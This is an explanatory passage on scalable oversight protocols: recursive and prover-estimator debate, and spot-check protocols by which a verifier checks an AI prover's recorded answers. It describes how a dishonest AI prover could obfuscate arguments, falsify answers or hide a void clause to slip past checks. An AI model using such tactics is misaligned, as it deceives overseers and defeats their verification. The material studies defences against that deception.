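### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. In a *recursive* debate, the advocate instead supports its claim with a few subclaims, the critic attacks one, and the advocate supports that one with further subclaims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest advocate can exploit this format.

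The advocate might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. To support this, it divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic learns from a fast test that the number is composite, so it knows that at least one of these claims is false. But to find out which, it would have to factor the number, which is infeasible at this length. The critic eventually has to guess, and the debate will most likely end in an interval without a factor, where the advocate is right. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had turned up in practical experiments with debate.

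Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because the advocate would have to write out a check of every possible factor. But an honest advocate also has to write out its complete argument, which in software would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every criticism a reviewer might make.

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the subclaims and changes the critic's task. The critic, now called the estimator, doesn't have to locate the flaw.

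1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The prover supports the claim with q subclaims. The estimator states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until they reach a question that a person can answer.

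The prover gains points if the next set of estimates, or in the end the person, moves the probability in the direction the prover named, and loses points if the probability moves the other way.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator assigns equal probability to each of the ten ways that exactly one subclaim could be false. Each subclaim therefore has a 90% chance of being true, and the conclusion, which needs all ten, has no chance. The prover can pick a subclaim and challenge the 90% as too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, and the tenth time it is false and the prover loses 0.9, so on average the prover gains nothing.

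Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that leave the prover almost nothing to gain on average. The estimator doesn't need vastly more computation than the prover if q, the number of subclaims at each level, is small. But the bound on that computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is ten.

An honest prover can win only under two assumptions. On nearly all questions, it must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The majority survives until a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of the total) turn out to be flawed, so ρ = 4. If the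 argument isn't stable, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't win on average.

The contract is much less stable than the drug claim. Dividing it into ten parts, each part into ten smaller ones, and so on down to single clauses takes four levels. Every part has to be acceptable, so ρ = 10. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, which is 1/100,000 here. The work the estimator needs to detect this payoff grows with the payoff's inverse square, which is 10 billion. Writing out a separate argument for each of the 10,000 clauses would take less work.

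The guarantee is also an average over questions, like the accuracy figure the student with the answer 42 already had. If training reaches an equilibrium of this game and the assumptions hold often enough, the prover answers a random question from μ correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a small target error. The first version of the main theorem, from 2025, contained an error in how it treated stability, which was found and fixed by three researchers who then joined as co-authors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some positive signs from earlier experiments in which language models debated in front of another language model.

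### One prover and a spot-check

Debate assumes that the two models are about equally capable, that training gives them the right incentives, and that one of them tells the truth. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, treats these assumptions as unrealistic and returns to a single prover. No single-prover method can work for every computation, so the paper restricts the computation or the oracle.

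A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers, and this has to hold for every input. For a robust computation, a verifier can spot-check the answers:

1. The prover carries out the whole procedure and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. The prover fixes this record so that it can't change any entry later.
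3. The prover proves that the procedure accepts if the answers are those in the record. This is now an ordinary computation, since the record takes the place of the oracle.
4. The verifier picks entries at random and puts those questions to the real oracle.

If ε = 1%, the verifier could make 460 random checks. If more than 1% of the recorded judgements are false, the probability that it misses them all is at most 0.99^460, or about 1%. If 1% or fewer are false, the verifier may well miss them, but the output is still correct because of robustness. The number of checks is the same for 10,000 judgements as for 10 million. Lowering the risk from 1% to one in a million takes about 1,380 checks.

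### When later questions depend on earlier answers

The spot-check has a gap when one answer determines the next question. Suppose the review first asks whether a clause limits liability. If the answer is "yes", it next asks whether the limit is high enough. If the answer is "no", it asks whether the wording is clear. A prover can hide a bad limit in clause 7,000 by recording a false "no" to the first question, then a true "yes" to the question about wording. If the verifier samples this second entry, the lawyer will confirm it, because the answer is true and nothing in the entry shows that it is the wrong question.

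If no question depends on an earlier answer, the questions follow from the contract alone, and an ordinary doubly-efficient proof is enough to show the verifier that the prover computed them correctly. Otherwise, the second group of questions depends on the first group of answers, most of which the verifier hasn't checked.

A separate proof that the second group of questions follows from the first group of answers would show only that the questions follow from *some* record close to the true one. This is because, to save time, checking that proof must also involve reading the record at only a few places. There can be a great many such records, and the prover can wait until it knows which entries the verifier wants to see before choosing a record that suits those entries.

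Chen, Kalai and Xi stop this by having the prover send a *checksum* of each group at the start. A small example shows how a checksum can tie the prover to one version. Take the record 4, 1, 3 and compute two numbers:

- the sum, 4 + 1 + 3 = 8;
- the sum weighted by position, 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 15.

Raising the entry at position i by c raises the sum by c and the weighted sum by i × c. Together, these changes determine c and i, so no two versions that each differ from 4, 1, 3 in at most one entry have the same checksum. The protocol extends this idea by using two numbers for every altered entry it has to allow for.

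Once the prover has sent the checksums, at most one version of each group is both close enough and consistent with them. The verifier then works backwards from the verdict. The first proof shows that the verdict follows from the recorded answers, and further proofs show that each group of questions follows from the answers before it. Each proof also confirms the checksums, and the oracle confirms every answer the verifier samples. The questions in the earliest group depend only on the contract, so an ordinary doubly-efficient proof is enough to check them.

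Robustness is a stronger requirement here because changing one answer can change which questions are asked later. The verdict has to stay the same even when the oracle answers those new questions truthfully. For example, if an early answer about which country's law applies determines every later question, changing it could change the whole review.

### Four protocols

Chen, Kalai and Xi give two proofs and two arguments. In the table, d is the number of groups of questions, D is the depth of the computation (the length of its longest chain of steps), n is the input length, and the two proofs have soundness error 2^-σ. The entries omit constant factors, and the first two rows also omit powers of logarithms.

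| Setting | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | every prover | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, d groups of questions | every prover | d × σ/ε | d × D |
| Robust, with cryptography | provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | 1 | log n |

In the cryptographic protocol for robust computations, the prover commits to the whole record with a hash, much as a company commits to its model's weights, and then opens the entries that the verifier picks. The protocol therefore doesn't need to go through the groups one by one. The published version makes 2/ε checks, or 200 for ε = 1%, and its theorem bounds the soundness error by 1/2. With 460 checks, the same argument lowers the bound to about 1%.

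The two proofs require more work from the verifier. Their messages grow with the tolerance ε times the number of recorded judgements, so a higher tolerance reduces the number of human judgements needed but makes the messages longer. For a million judgements and ε = 1%, the messages contain at least on the order of 10,000 items.

#### Oracles that are polynomials

The *low-degree* protocol requires an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial and also answers questions at points such as a = 5 and b = 3, but the protocol doesn't require robustness. Any database of yes/no entries can be extended to such a polynomial, just as (a or b) became a + b − ab in the sum-check example.

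The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all its questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. If every answer is right, F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u) at every point u. The verifier picks one random u, has the prover open F(u) and G(u), and asks the oracle one question, G(u), to check that the answer equals F(u). If F is wrong anywhere, F(u) and the oracle's answer to G(u) are different polynomials in u of limited degree, so they almost always differ at a random point, as in sum-check.

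There is only one question, but answering it takes a lot of work. The value of such an extension at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, so somebody the user trusts has to go through all the data to compute it. A database operator could do that, but a lawyer can't, because no clause corresponds to the point a = 5, b = 3.

### One void clause

The contract fails the robustness test because changing a single judgement from "acceptable" to "void" changes the verdict. With 10,000 judgements, it isn't robust for any ε of 1/10,000 or more. If one clause is void and the prover records it as acceptable, 460 random checks have a less than 5% chance of finding the error. The contract can include a term that keeps the other clauses in force if a court strikes one down, but this helps the user little if the void clause was the one that limited their liability.

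Chen, Kalai and Xi defend robustness by pointing out that people make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few human answers doesn't mean much. If the lawyer misjudges 1% of clauses, the lawyer will wrongly object to about 100 clauses in a perfect contract of 10,000, and the verdict will almost never be "every clause is acceptable". They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

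Redundancy works well against random mistakes. If five lawyers judge each clause independently and each is wrong 1% of the time, the probability that all 10,000 majority verdicts are right is about 91%. Redundancy doesn't work against a dishonest prover, who can choose where to lie. To hide one void clause, the prover has to falsify three of the five judgements about it. That is 3 out of 50,000, a smaller share than the 1 out of 10,000 it would have to falsify without redundancy. However many lawyers judge each clause, the share is above 1 in 20,000 and at most 1 in 10,000. With 2/ε checks, where ε is this share, the verifier would need at least 20,000 judgements to check a contract that a lawyer could judge in full with 10,000.

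Debate is the better tool for a contract with one bad clause, provided that the critic can find the clause and the lawyers agree about it. Spot-checks suit questions that add up a lot of evidence. Suppose 600 studies test a drug, 400 of them find no benefit, and the prover claims that most of them favour it. The prover must misreport at least 100 studies, a sixth of the total, just to reach a tie, and 26 random checks would expose this with a probability of about 99%. If 301 studies found no benefit and 299 favoured the drug, misreporting a single study would produce a tie. The designer therefore has to exclude near-ties or allow either answer for them, as with the tolerance λ for approximate answers.

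Chen, Kalai and Xi haven't tested their protocols and don't know how many realistic tasks are robust enough. They also assume somebody can write the procedure down, even if it would take too long to carry out. For the contract review, a lawyer would have to list every question in advance. They leave open what to do about tasks for which nobody can write such a list.
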